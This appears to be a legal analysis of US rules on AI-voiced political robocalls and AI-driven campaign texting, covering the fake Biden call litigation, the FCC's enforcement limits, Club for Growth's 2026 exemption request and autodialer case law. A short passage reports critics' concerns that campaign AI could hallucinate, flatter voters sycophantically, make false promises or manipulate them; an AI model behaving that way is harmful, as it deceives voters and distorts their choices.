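Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know which of these arguments, if any, persuaded the jurors. The impersonation defence might help someone else who clones a politician's voice, but the straw-poll defence would not help in an ordinary election. None of the charges depended on whether the voters had consented to the calls.

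### The League of Women Voters' suit

The civil case came closest to addressing the consent question. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting in federal court. They relied on the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political calls. All three voters had received the call on a home landline.

Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that political calls to landlines don't need consent, a position broadly in line with the FCC's consumer guide. In *Order* (2025), Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire did not decide whether the fake Biden calls qualified for that exemption. He held that even exempt calls must offer a working opt-out, and that telling people to call the private number of someone uninvolved in the calls did not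 meet that requirement.

The recording also told listeners to press two, but the judge did not discuss that instruction when rejecting the opt-out. It probably would not have helped the defendants, because the rule requires callers to offer an opt-out within two seconds of identifying themselves, and this offer came at the end of a message that never truthfully identified the caller.

Under this part of the ruling, a campaign that relies on the landline exemption and gets the opt-out wrong could face a TCPA claim over every such call, even if its AI voice is polite, accurate and open about being software.

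The defendants also argued that the calls contained misinformation, not threats, and that none of the three voters had believed them. Judge McAuliffe replied that the Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to intimidate voters, so it didn't matter that this one had failed. He read the message as a threat that anyone who voted in the primary would lose or weaken their vote in November. Because that reasoning depends on what the caller says, it would apply to conversational AI that tried to frighten voters away from the polls, even if they had consented to the call, but not to software that merely argued for a candidate.

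The companies then settled. Lingo's terms are confidential, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs. Life and Voice Broadcasting both acknowledged in a consent judgment that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported.

Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), which Judge McAuliffe accepted, recommended damages for each voter of $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. The magistrate judge tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, for $22,500 altogether.

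The acquittal was no obstacle, because the civil claims rested on different laws and needed only to be more likely true than not.

*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* does not seem to be an important precedent, at least on the TCPA, although Free Speech For People's case page describes it as one. Kramer conceded the facts in the complaint by defaulting, and nobody argued his side. The magistrate judge found him liable under the landline provision without analysing the political exemption or considering what "artificial" means. The only case in which Kramer defended himself was the criminal trial, which he won.

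The court also banned Kramer nationwide from spoofing election calls, misrepresenting where they come from, or running a robocall campaign that intimidates voters. He may not use an autodialer to play recordings that imitate a real person's voice saying things that person never said without the consent of the person imitated (the voter's consent is not enough). The order would not stop Kramer from using an invented voice like Ashley's, as long as he displayed an accurate caller ID number and met the disclosure rules.

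### Earlier political cases

The FCC has penalised political callers for ignoring the consent rule, but the best-known example did not involve AI. In 2020 Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, two conservative activists, sent recorded calls warning people against voting by mail. In 2023 the FCC fined them about $5.13 million under the TCPA for calling mobile phones without consent. The voice was a recording, so the FCC did not have to consider what makes a voice artificial.

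That penalty is a better guide than Kramer's to what might happen to a campaign that used Ashley to call people without their consent. It suggests that political content does not protect a caller who reaches mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice. But Burkman and Wohl's message was also false and frightening, so the FCC might be less eager to pursue a campaign whose only offence was making polite, accurate calls without consent.

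The other cases against the two men depended on what the message said. In Ohio, they pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022. In New York, a civil rights group and several voters sued them under the Voting Rights Act and other laws. The federal court held that intimidation need not involve violence and can include messages that make voters fear legal trouble, economic harm or surveillance. It ruled against the two men in 2023, and in 2024 they agreed to pay up to $1.25 million. Judge McAuliffe relied on the New York rulings when he let the League's case go ahead.

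The Idaho case is closer to Kramer's. Scott Rhodes, who lived in Idaho, made thousands of spoofed calls in 2018, some attacking candidates in that year's elections. In 2024, the government won a $9.9 million penalty against him, again for false caller ID rather than lack of consent.

Private suits against campaigns and parties have not filled the enforcement gap. In *O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party* (2014), a candidate sued the party over a robocall that lacked the disclosures required by state law. The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled against him because he had neither received the call nor shown that it had injured him. Jacob Howard's suit against the Republican National Committee over a texted video also failed.

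Because only three voters sued in the League's case, the TCPA damages came to $4,500, or $1,500 per voter. A class action over all 9,581 calls could have sought millions.

### Who has paid

Kramer told the Associated Press in December 2025 that he would not pay the $22,500, and he had already refused to pay the FCC's $6 million penalty (Insurance Journal, 2025). There seems to be no public report since then of a payment or of a federal suit to collect the penalty. Lingo agreed to pay its $1 million, but published accounts of the settlement do not confirm that it paid.

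Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, but only the voters have a court judgment. It earns interest, and they can try to enforce it against his property. The FCC has an order, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that such an order can do little by itself.

*FCC v. AT&T* arose from fines on mobile carriers over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers argued that the FCC was denying them a jury trial. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one, but only because the FCC's orders are not binding. The Court wrote that the orders "did not create an obligation to pay".

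Someone who ignores an FCC penalty therefore owes nothing unless the Justice Department sues and wins. The court hears the case from the beginning, with a jury if the defendant wants one, and gives no weight to the FCC's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) adds that no interest builds up in the meantime and that the government has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until late September 2029.

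If the Justice Department sues, Kramer could tell his story to a second jury. He would have a harder time there than in Belknap County, since the government would need to meet only the lower civil standard of proof and the spoofing law applies whether or not the primary was a real election. If the department doesn't sue, the penalty is "effectively unenforceable", according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Loyaan Egal, who co-wrote that article, ran the FCC's enforcement bureau when it investigated Kramer.

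Robocallers have little to fear from the Justice Department, which actively pursued only two of nine FCC referrals in almost six years. The department often cannot find the people responsible, or it decides that other cases matter more. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2023 the government collected none of the penalties the FCC imposed that year, including the fine on Burkman and Wohl.

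Winning in court does not guarantee payment either. In 2024 the department obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that had facilitated billions of illegal robocalls, but payment was suspended because the company could not afford it. The Congressional Research Service describes the Idaho penalty as "recovered", but lawyers use that word both for winning a judgment and for collecting the money, so it is unclear whether Rhodes has paid.

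Phone companies are easier to influence because they deal with the FCC constantly and have a business to protect. On 6 February 2024, sixteen days after the fake Biden calls, the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also announced that other providers could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if the company did not act within 48 hours. That is a serious threat to a phone company, and the FCC could make it without waiting for the Justice Department or a jury.

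## The 2026 request to let campaigns call mobile phones with AI voices

On 31 August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. The consent rule is the main legal obstacle for a caller like Ashley, and voters can sue callers who break it without waiting for a regulator to act. If the FCC granted the request, any campaign could use conversational AI to call almost any voter's mobile phone up to three times a month. The FCC does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

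### What Club for Growth asked for

According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), Club for Growth's petition asks the FCC to allow noncommercial political calls to mobile phones to use an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including an AI-generated voice". Michael Donnelly, the group's chief operating officer and general counsel, signed the petition. The permission would apply to callers generally, so the group's opponents could use it too.

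The group proposed the same conditions that already apply to calls to landlines. A caller could make at most three such calls to a line in any 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The calls also could not cost the recipient anything. None of these conditions would require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI.

Club for Growth said that it and its affiliated political committees wanted to use AI calling tools before the midterm elections on 3 November. Its request would cover conversational AI, but also calls that play everyone the same thirty-second recording of an actor, which are much closer to the kind of call Congress had in mind in 1991.

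### Why a waiver would not be enough

Club for Growth called its filing a petition for "expedited waiver". The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), which opened the request to public comment, notes that the petition "also seeks an exemption".

The consent requirement appears in both the TCPA and the FCC's regulation. The FCC can waive its own regulation for good cause, but it cannot waive an act of Congress. If it waived only the regulation, a voter could still sue under the TCPA for $500 a call.

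Congress allowed the FCC to exempt calls to mobile phones from the statutory requirement, by rule or by order, if the calls cost the recipient nothing. The FCC may attach any conditions it considers necessary to protect privacy. Because an order is enough, the FCC would not have to write a regulation first, which may be why Club for Growth thought it could get an answer in two months.

A campaign cannot tell from a voter's phone number whether a call would meet the requirement that it be free. For the exemptions it has already granted, the FCC insists that a call neither cost the recipient money nor use up the minutes in their plan. Many American plans now include unlimited calls, but some prepaid ones do not. A conversation about taxes could last ten minutes, compared with a minute or less for a delivery notice. If the voter's plan counted those minutes, the campaign would probably lose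 the exemption for that call.

Lawyers could also disagree about the privacy wording, which the National Consumer Law Center read in an earlier Supreme Court brief as a limit on which exemptions the FCC may grant. On that reading, the FCC would struggle to justify allowing calls to nearly every mobile phone without consent. Opponents can also point out that Congress expressly let the FCC exempt noncommercial calls to landlines but did not do the same for mobile phones.

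Club for Growth could reply that the provision on mobile phones names no categories, so it leaves the choice to the FCC, and that the privacy wording applies only to the conditions. This reading seems closer to the text. The FCC would still have to explain how allowing three calls a month from each caller, with no limit on the number of callers, protects privacy.

The TRACED Act also requires any exemption to define the callers, the people they may call and the number of calls. Club for Growth's three-call limit meets the last requirement, but its proposal would essentially let anyone make political calls to anyone.

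EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the FCC in October that "political calls" has no workable definition. A call asking for a vote is plainly political, but a newspaper's election poll is harder to classify, as is a call from a group that raises money in a candidate's name and spends most of it on more fundraising. The landline exemption largely avoids this problem because it covers noncommercial calls on any subject.

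### Whether delivery notices are a good precedent

Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, compared the group's calls to those the FCC already exempts, such as calls about packages, bank accounts and doctor's appointments, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). He also told the Associated Press that talking with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as "a delivery update".

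The exemption for delivery notices dates from 2014, when the FCC granted a request from the Cargo Airline Association. A year later the FCC added certain messages from banks and healthcare providers. Here are the main conditions in the FCC's regulation as of July 2026, next to Club for Growth's proposal:

| Caller | Whom it may call | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | The person receiving the package | The delivery | One notice per package, with extra notices if nobody is there to sign |
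| Bank | A customer, on a number the customer gave | Fraud, security breaches and money transfers | Three messages per event over three days |
| Healthcare provider | A patient, on a number the patient gave | Appointments, test results and other care | One message a day and three a week |
| Political caller (proposed) | Anyone with a mobile phone | Any noncommercial political subject | Three calls per caller in 30 days |

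The proposal's numerical limits are stricter than those in the healthcare exemption. But political callers could phone strangers, while couriers, banks and clinics can contact only people they already serve, and most people deal with few of them.

The existing exemptions also forbid advertising, and they cover information that the recipient probably wants, such as when a parcel will arrive, whereas a persuasion call mainly serves the campaign. The bank exemption is narrower than McIntosh's comparison suggests, because a bank can use it to warn a customer about fraud but not to seek repayment of an overdraft.

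Mortgage servicing calls resemble these notices more closely than political calls do, because they concern loans that people already have. The FCC still turned down a request to exempt them, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*.

According to JD Supra's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*, credit unions have asked the FCC to drop what they called "antiquated distinctions" between informational calls to landlines and to mobile phones. Club for Growth now makes a similar argument for uniform rules. As of July 2026, the regulation had no general exemption for credit unions' informational calls.

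The comparison with delivery notices is even weaker for AI calls that hold a conversation. In 2024, EPIC and other consumer groups told the FCC that AI calls are likely to deceive or confuse people if they are interactive or clone someone's voice to misrepresent the caller. Interaction was Ashley's whole purpose, but a delivery notice can work without interaction or a cloned voice.

None of this answers McIntosh's constitutional argument, which is stronger than the comparison. Courts generally protect political speech more than commercial speech, so it is odd that a courier can call a mobile phone without consent when a candidate cannot. JD Supra describes an earlier lawsuit, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, in which political groups of different persuasions made this argument. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down an exception for government debt collectors but kept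 the consent rule.

Club for Growth's own proposal would also favour some subjects over others. A charity using an AI voice to remind people about a blood drive would still need their consent.

### Lawsuits, languages and polls

Club for Growth told the FCC, "Current TCPA rules chill important political speech." The risk of damages makes that plausible. In comments on the FCC's rules, the Institute for Free Speech (2025) argued that awards of up to $1,500 a call encourage nuisance suits, even over lawful calls. It added that political opponents have an extra reason to sue. A local candidate who used an AI voice to call 1,000 mobile phones from a bad list could owe up to $1.5 million.

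The institute was writing about calls dialled from databases, but a candidate might be just as afraid of a lawsuit over AI voices. The exemption would only reduce that fear, since voters could still sue over a fourth call or a faulty opt-out.

Club for Growth also says AI calls would let campaigns speak to voters in more languages, which is plausible. A campaign that can't find volunteers who speak Hmong or Tagalog could use AI to call voters who speak those languages and might otherwise hear nothing from the campaign.

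The group's argument about polling also has some merit. An automated poll can call landlines without consent but not mobile phones, so it misses people who have only a mobile, who tend to be younger. Letting pollsters call them would help reduce that bias, but the results could still be skewed because people willing to talk politics with a machine may differ from people who hang up.

Both arguments would support a narrower exemption, such as one for genuine polls or for calls in languages that few volunteers speak. Club for Growth asked for an exemption that also covers persuasion calls in English.

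Club for Growth also says that the calls it wants to make are not robocalls. The FCC uses that word for any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and Club for Growth would not need the exemption if its calls had neither. The claim fits everyday usage better, because people usually use the word for a recording that can't respond to them. But the request also covers ordinary recordings, which makes the claim less convincing.

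### How many calls voters could get

Advocates consider the three-call limit meaningless because so many campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits could each call up to the limit, according to the National Consumer Law Center's appeal *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026).

If 20 organisations took an interest in a close race, together they could call the same mobile phone 60 times in 30 days, or twice a day. Americans each received about 13 robocalls of all kinds in April 2026. Club for Growth and its affiliated committees might count as several callers, each allowed three calls in that period.

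Few voters would get close to 60 calls, and the national total might hardly change. Americans received nearly 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). If a group called 100 million mobile phones three times each, it would add 300 million calls, less than 1% of that total. The nuisance would come from many groups calling the same voters in the same few weeks, which AI makes cheaper for all of them.

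Rouzer also objects that callers would have ten days to act on a request to stop. The landline rule in fact allows ten business days, so a voter who opted out on 20 October 2026 might have had no protection until election day, 3 November. The three-call limit would reduce the problem, since a group that had already called once could call only twice more. But it would not help a voter who had to opt out separately with each of 20 groups.

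The opt-out condition may change. In October 2025 the FCC was considering proposals that put the automated opt-out requirement in question, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected to them.

Club for Growth can fairly say that landline owners already live with these rules. When Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, most people's only phone was a landline, and many people now have only a mobile. EPIC replied that an unwanted political call to a mobile phone is at least as disruptive as a non-political one. People also carry their mobiles to work and to bed, so a call to a mobile is more likely to interrupt something than a call to a landline.

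### Deception and the loss of a deterrent

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". She told the Associated Press that groups with undisclosed donors had already used AI to make candidates appear to say inflammatory things. She believed that dropping the consent rule would bring such messages to nearly every voter's phone.

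Other critics worry more about AI's conversations with voters. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned that AI could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate a voter with incomplete information, the Associated Press reported. Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said voters might not know what the software was recording about them or how the campaign would use it.

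Rouzer warns of hallucination, in which a chatbot states falsehoods as fact, and sycophancy, its tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Ashley's mistakes when the conversation went off topic show that hallucination is a realistic concern, at least for software of that period. Rouzer also claims that AI conversations could push people toward extremism, but this is more speculative, and the appeal cites no evidence from political calls.

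Requiring consent is an imprecise way to prevent any of this, because it determines who gets a call but not what the caller tells them. A campaign can already use the same software to mislead people on landlines, and a human volunteer can mislead them too.

Harper's argument about deterrence is better. Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but Harper said that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Whether a call breaks the consent rule depends on whether the caller had consent, whereas a regulator who alleges deception has to show that a statement was false and often that the caller meant to deceive.

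The FCC's case against Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl over their 2020 robocalls rested on missing consent, so the agency did not need to prove that they had lied. If the requested exemption had been in place, the FCC would first have had to show that they had broken one of its conditions. It might well have succeeded, since deceptive callers do not usually take care to identify themselves or offer a working opt-out. But a deceptive caller with good legal advice could meet every condition, and the FCC would then have to rely on other laws.

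### What a grant would change

With the exemption, the campaign that called 40,000 mobile phones without consent would owe nothing for those calls if it met the conditions, instead of risking at least $20 million.

A campaign that broke the exemption's conditions would again be liable for its calls. In the case over the fake Biden calls, Judge McAuliffe ruled that even an exempt call must offer a working opt-out. If the request were granted, that ruling would become useful to people called on mobile phones as well as landlines.

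Campaigns would still have to identify themselves at the start of each call, and they could not fake their caller ID to defraud or harm anyone. State robocall laws, some of them stricter than the TCPA, would remain in force. Sales calls to mobile phones would still need written consent, and the request would not allow AI calls to emergency lines or hospital rooms.

Because the exemption would cover only calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, a campaign would still need consent to use an autodialer to connect a live volunteer to a voter's mobile phone, but not to call with an AI voice. The TCPA usually treats live callers more leniently, and the exemption would reverse that. This might not matter often, since few modern dialling systems count as autodialers under the Supreme Court's narrow definition.

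The exemption would also remove one of the main legal reasons for campaigns to text voters instead of calling them with AI voices. It would not apply to texts, because they contain no voice.

### The election passed without a ruling

The FCC moved quickly at first, seeking comment on 4 September, four days after the filing, in a notice that also covered a separate petition about bulk texting. Two days earlier, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) had called fighting illegal robocalls the agency's "top consumer‑protection priority". Granting the request would not strictly contradict this, since the calls would become legal, but voters might not distinguish them from illegal robocalls.

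The deadline for replies was 19 October, 15 days before the election, and the Associated Press reported that a decision could come by the end of that month. Gomez, Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to changing the rules so late. In a statement on 8 October, reported by The Dispute Index, Gomez warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". A late change would have given voters little time to learn about it and regulators little time to act on complaints before the vote.

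That objection is much weaker now that the election is over, but so is Club for Growth's case for an expedited decision. Gomez's two colleagues could still grant the request without her vote. They may be attracted by the group's claim that the change would allow "the beneficial use of AI" in line with the goals of the FCC and the Trump administration (quoted in Schenck, 2026, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*).

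The FCC's notice includes no end date for the exemption, so a grant in 2027 could apply throughout the next presidential campaign. In the meantime, a campaign that uses an AI voice to call mobile phones without consent risks the full damages, and a later exemption probably would not excuse calls the campaign had already made.

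## Text conversations run by software

A campaign that has AI text voters' mobile phones from a list needs their consent only if it uses an autodialer. The Supreme Court interpreted that term so narrowly in 2021 that most campaigns probably don't use one. AI voice calls need consent because the voice is artificial, but that rule doesn't cover texts because the Ninth Circuit held in *Trim* that a voice must be audible.

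The FCC makes the same distinction. The September 2026 draft of its order on opt-outs, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), counts every call with an artificial or prerecorded voice as a robocall, but counts a text as one only if the sender used an autodialer. If a campaign never needed a voter's consent to text them, a voter who replies "stop" has no consent to withdraw, and the federal rules on withdrawing consent do not require the campaign to end the conversation.

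Campaigns have other reasons to text. The Institute for Free Speech told the FCC in 2025 that some e-marketing professionals believe people read 97% of texts within 15 minutes. That estimate may be too high, but even half that rate would appeal to a campaign whose calls go unanswered.

### What counts as an autodialer

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account linked to his number. He had never had a Facebook account and could not stop the texts. He sued, arguing that Facebook had used an autodialer because its system stored phone numbers and texted them automatically. The Ninth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021).

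The case depended on the grammar of the autodialer definition, which requires equipment to be able to "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid argued that the generator phrase modified only "produce", so any equipment that stored and dialled numbers would qualify. Facebook argued that it modified both verbs.

The Court found Facebook's reading more natural. Library members who are told that they may "reserve or renew books, using the website" will assume that they can do both on the website. The Court also noted that Congress in 1991 was worried about machines that dialled emergency lines at random or tied up all of an organisation's consecutively numbered lines. Duguid's reading went far beyond that problem and would have classed virtually every modern mobile phone as an autodialer.

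Duguid warned that number generators might soon be obsolete and that the restriction would then cover little. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology. Eight justices joined the opinion, and Justice Alito agreed only with the result.

A campaign typically starts with a list of registered voters, adds phone numbers from a data company, and selects the people it wants, such as Democrats under 35 in one county. Its texting platform stores and dials those people's numbers and doesn't need to generate any. The Institute for Free Speech reads *Duguid* as leaving this kind of texting outside the autodialer restriction. On that reading, it doesn't matter how long the list is or whether anyone at the campaign presses a key while the texts go out.

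A plaintiff could still base an argument on the word "capacity", because the definition depends on what the equipment can do, not just on what the campaign did with it. Many AI systems can write and run computer code, and a program that generates random telephone numbers takes only a few lines. But an ordinary laptop can run the same program. A court that followed *Duguid* closely would probably look for a number generator in the texting platform itself, not just software that could build one.

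### Peer-to-peer texting

Before 2021, campaigns could not rely on this reading, and many used peer-to-peer texting instead. The platform shows a volunteer or paid worker a voter's name and a prepared message. The worker clicks to send it, and the next voter appears. If a voter replies, the worker can choose a scripted answer, edit it, or write a new one. Campaigns reasoned that a text sent by hand needs no consent, however many the worker sends.

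In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of texting companies and their users, asked the FCC to confirm this. The NAACP and Vote.org supported the request. The National Consumer Law Center and other groups opposed it, saying the worker's involvement was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless".

The FCC's consumer bureau largely sided with the P2P Alliance in *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020). It said that sending a large number of texts does not make a platform an autodialer. A platform is not an autodialer if a person must "actively and affirmatively" dial each number by hand for it to send a text.

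But the bureau did not approve any actual platform, because it lacked the evidence to tell whether any worked as the alliance described. Raney's *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis*, which the political consultants' trade association shared with its members, overstates the decision when it reports that the FCC "ruled" that peer-to-peer systems are not autodialers. A campaign whose platform could send a batch of texts after a single click could not rely on the ruling.

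The bureau also discussed consent, which would protect a campaign even if its platform counted as an autodialer. People who knowingly give out their number for a purpose have in effect agreed to calls and texts for that purpose. A supporter who types a mobile number into a campaign's sign-up form has therefore probably agreed to texts from that campaign. Consent is less clear for someone who put the number on a voter registration form, since that person gave it to an election office. The bureau noted that an intermediary may pass on a person's consent but cannot consent on that person's behalf.

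Consumer groups appealed to the full commission within a month. They said peer-to-peer platforms existed to let campaigns and telemarketers send "thousands of identical texts in a short period of time", according to a press release from NCLC (2020). The appeal was pending for almost six years. In October 2025 the FCC announced that it would dismiss a group of old petitions unless the people who filed them objected, and the consumer groups did not object. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) ended the appeal on 12 May 2026 without deciding who was right. TCPAWorld's *FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions* (2026) suggests that the groups may have lost interest because *Duguid* had largely overshadowed the dispute.

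### The Shields petition

Nine days after that dismissal, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to take up the same question. He asked it to rule that a platform is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being for the sole purpose of clicking" a send button thousands of times an hour. The FCC invited comments on his petition and Club for Growth's request in September 2026, but does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

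Shields has a good point about the facts. Someone who sends 3,600 texts an hour clicks once a second, which leaves no time to read the message or think about the person receiving it. Voters would not notice if a machine did the clicking instead.

Whether the platform uses a random or sequential number generator now matters more than the human's role. Even if the FCC ignored the clicking, the platform would be a system that automatically texts a stored list of numbers, as Facebook's did in *Duguid*. Shields would still need to show that it uses such a generator. The FCC could grant the petition anyway, but after *McLaughlin* a trial judge would not have to follow the agency and would still have to follow the Supreme Court.

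### When software writes the replies

Peer-to-peer texting began with people on both ends. Campaigns have since added AI. Before the 2026 midterms, Javaid described campaign text bots trained to sound like candidates. It is hard to tell how common such bots were, or how often a person approved each reply before it went out.

The legally safest arrangement is for the AI to draft a reply and a worker to click to send it. The bureau's test was whether a person dialled each number and sent each message. The P2P Alliance had told the FCC that its senders could decide what to write, but the bureau did not make this part of the test. A worker who sends AI-written messages without reading them therefore seems to pass as easily as one who writes every word.

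If the worker sends only the opening text and the AI answers by itself from then on, or if software handles the whole exchange, the platform can send messages without a person and the 2020 ruling no longer protects it. The campaign can still rely on *Duguid*, because its numbers come from a list. Removing the last human from the conversation therefore probably doesn't create a duty to get consent.

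A cautious campaign might still have a person click to send each text. This would give it a second defence if a court found a number generator in the platform, and it might need that defence in any state with stricter autodialer rules.

The campaign that called 40,000 mobile phones with an AI voice risked owing at least $20 million under the TCPA. If the same AI had texted those people instead, using numbers from a voter list, the campaign would probably have owed nothing under that law, even if the AI had made the same arguments and kept the conversation going for longer.

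If a court found that the platform was an autodialer, texting could cost more than calling. Each text might count as a separate call, so an exchange with five AI messages could cost $2,500 instead of $500. The campaign would argue that a voter who writes back has agreed to a reply. That argument is reasonable for the later messages but does not apply to the first.

The voter also gets less information by text, because the duty to identify the caller does not apply.

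### A text that carries a voice

Campaigns can also include a recorded voice in a text message, as the Republican National Committee did with a video of Ivanka Trump. Jacob Howard received the video on 24 October 2020, ten days before the presidential election, with a written message urging him to vote and a link to find an early voting site. The video downloaded to his phone automatically and appeared as a still picture with a play button. He sued on behalf of everyone who had received such a video from the committee without consent over the previous four years, seeking at least $500 per violation.

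In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit began by holding that the text was a "call". It had reached the same conclusion in 2009 by deferring to the FCC, but the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so this time the court reached it independently. It reasoned that calling someone means trying to communicate with them by telephone, and that a text does this. A text also interrupts people much as a ringing phone does, by lighting up the screen, making a sound or vibrating.

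This part of the decision helps voters because a campaign in the Ninth Circuit cannot avoid the autodialer rule by arguing that texts are not calls, even if a judge gives the FCC's opinion no weight.

The second holding, that a recorded voice counts only if the caller uses it to begin the call, helped the party. The majority based this holding on the statute's verbs, "make" and "initiate". The "call" Howard received began with written words and a silent picture, so the party had not used the recording to make it.

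The majority thought it would lead to absurd results if the law covered a recorded voice at any point in a call. A business that called a customer and then put them on hold could break the law by playing a recorded message or a song with words, but not by playing instrumental music.

Judge Rawlinson, who dissented, accused the majority of adding a word to the statute. Congress prohibited making a call "using" a recorded voice and didn't require the voice to come first. The video arrived with the text, so in her view it was part of the call. This reading is at least as natural as the majority's, since someone can make a call using an interpreter whether or not the interpreter speaks first. But it would also make it presumptively unlawful to text anyone a video with a voice in it without their prior consent, and the majority warned that this could raise serious free-speech problems.

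The title of EPIC's *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026) shows that the group disapproves of the result. EPIC and the National Consumer Law Center had filed a brief supporting Howard.

### A link to a talking AI

*Howard* seems to let campaigns use an AI voice without first getting consent if the voter has to tap to hear it. A campaign could text a voter, "Questions about the school levy? Tap to talk to our AI assistant." The link would open a web page where a program like Ashley started speaking. This would be slightly easier for the campaign to defend than the text in *Howard*, because the campaign's text would contain no voice, while the party's text had already put a recording on Howard's phone.

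Small changes in the design could matter. The Ninth Circuit majority pointed out that Howard could tell from the picture what he would hear if he pressed play. Suppose instead that the text said only that the voter's polling place had changed, and the link opened an AI voice arguing for a candidate. The voter would have tapped the link without choosing to hear the voice. A court might still say that the call had begun silently, but the campaign's case would be less sympathetic.

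The result might also be different for a video that plays automatically. The majority said Howard would have lost even if he had set his phone to play videos automatically, because choosing that setting would have amounted to consent. It added that he had not claimed such settings were common enough for a sender to expect them. Both points would be much weaker if phone makers turned automatic playback on for everyone.

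The decision would not allow the software to call the voter. If a text said "Reply YES and our AI will call you", the resulting call would be a new one that began with an artificial voice, so the campaign would need consent. The reply would probably provide it, since consent to a political call does not require a signed agreement. The campaign would have a stronger case for consent if the text had made clear that the caller would be an AI.

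This is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that a recorded voicemail still intrudes on people's privacy as soon as they play it, since they have to press something to hear a voicemail too. In the western states, a campaign can apparently text a recording to a stranger's mobile phone but not leave the same recording as a voicemail. The best explanation is probably that the picture with the play button showed people that they would hear a recording, whereas someone who opens a voicemail may expect a message from a live person.

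Plaintiffs in other circuits can still argue for the dissent's reading, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out.

### The split over do-not-call suits

Judges disagree over whether a text is a "telephone call" in do-not-call suits, and the question has reached the appeals courts. By July 2026, at least ten federal trial-court decisions had held that a text is not a telephone call, and at least twice as many had held that it is, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented texts to DNC numbers* (2026).

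On 14 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sided with the smaller group. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, people had sued a company that kept texting them ads for home sleep tests after they replied "stop" or joined the Do Not Call Registry. The court held that in 1991 nobody would have understood "telephone call" to include a text. It also noted that Congress defined a telephone solicitation as a "call or message" but left out "message" when it gave people the right to sue.

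The ruling ended a disagreement among trial judges in Illinois. *Another Court Says Texts Are Calls Under TCPA Do-Not-Call Rules* (Backman and Taub, 2025) reported that one of those judges had held in November 2025 that people could sue over promotional texts. The National Law Review sees a conflict between the ruling and *Howard* that the Supreme Court might want to resolve, although the two cases concerned different parts of the statute. An appeal on the same question was pending in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama.

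The do-not-call rules cover only solicitations, so the outcome hardly matters for a text that only asks for a vote. The Seventh Circuit applied this limit even to a business in *Hulce v. Zipongo*. According to Justia's *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, it held that messages promoting free services were not solicitations because they did not urge the recipient to buy anything.

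The reasoning in *Steidinger* could still affect political texts indirectly. A defendant might argue that if a text was not a "telephone call" in 1991, it was not a "call" under the autodialer provision either. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on that provision, and the Ninth Circuit has rejected the argument. If other courts accepted it, even a campaign that texted randomly generated numbers would not need consent under the TCPA.

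### What the carriers require

Since the TCPA doesn't restrict most political texting, the mobile carriers' rules are more likely to affect a campaign. Carriers generally require organisations to register before they send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The sender tells a company called The Campaign Registry who it is and what kind of messages it plans to send. Political committees usually also have to verify their identity through a service such as Campaign Verify.

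Under the carriers' guidelines, bulk senders should have the recipient's permission and stop when someone replies "stop". As written, the guidelines are stricter than the TCPA because they apply even when the sender does not use an autodialer. Carriers also generally treat peer-to-peer platforms as bulk senders, so a campaign still has to register even if a worker clicks "send". Carriers do not seem to enforce the permission requirement very strictly, since many voters get texts from campaigns they have never contacted.

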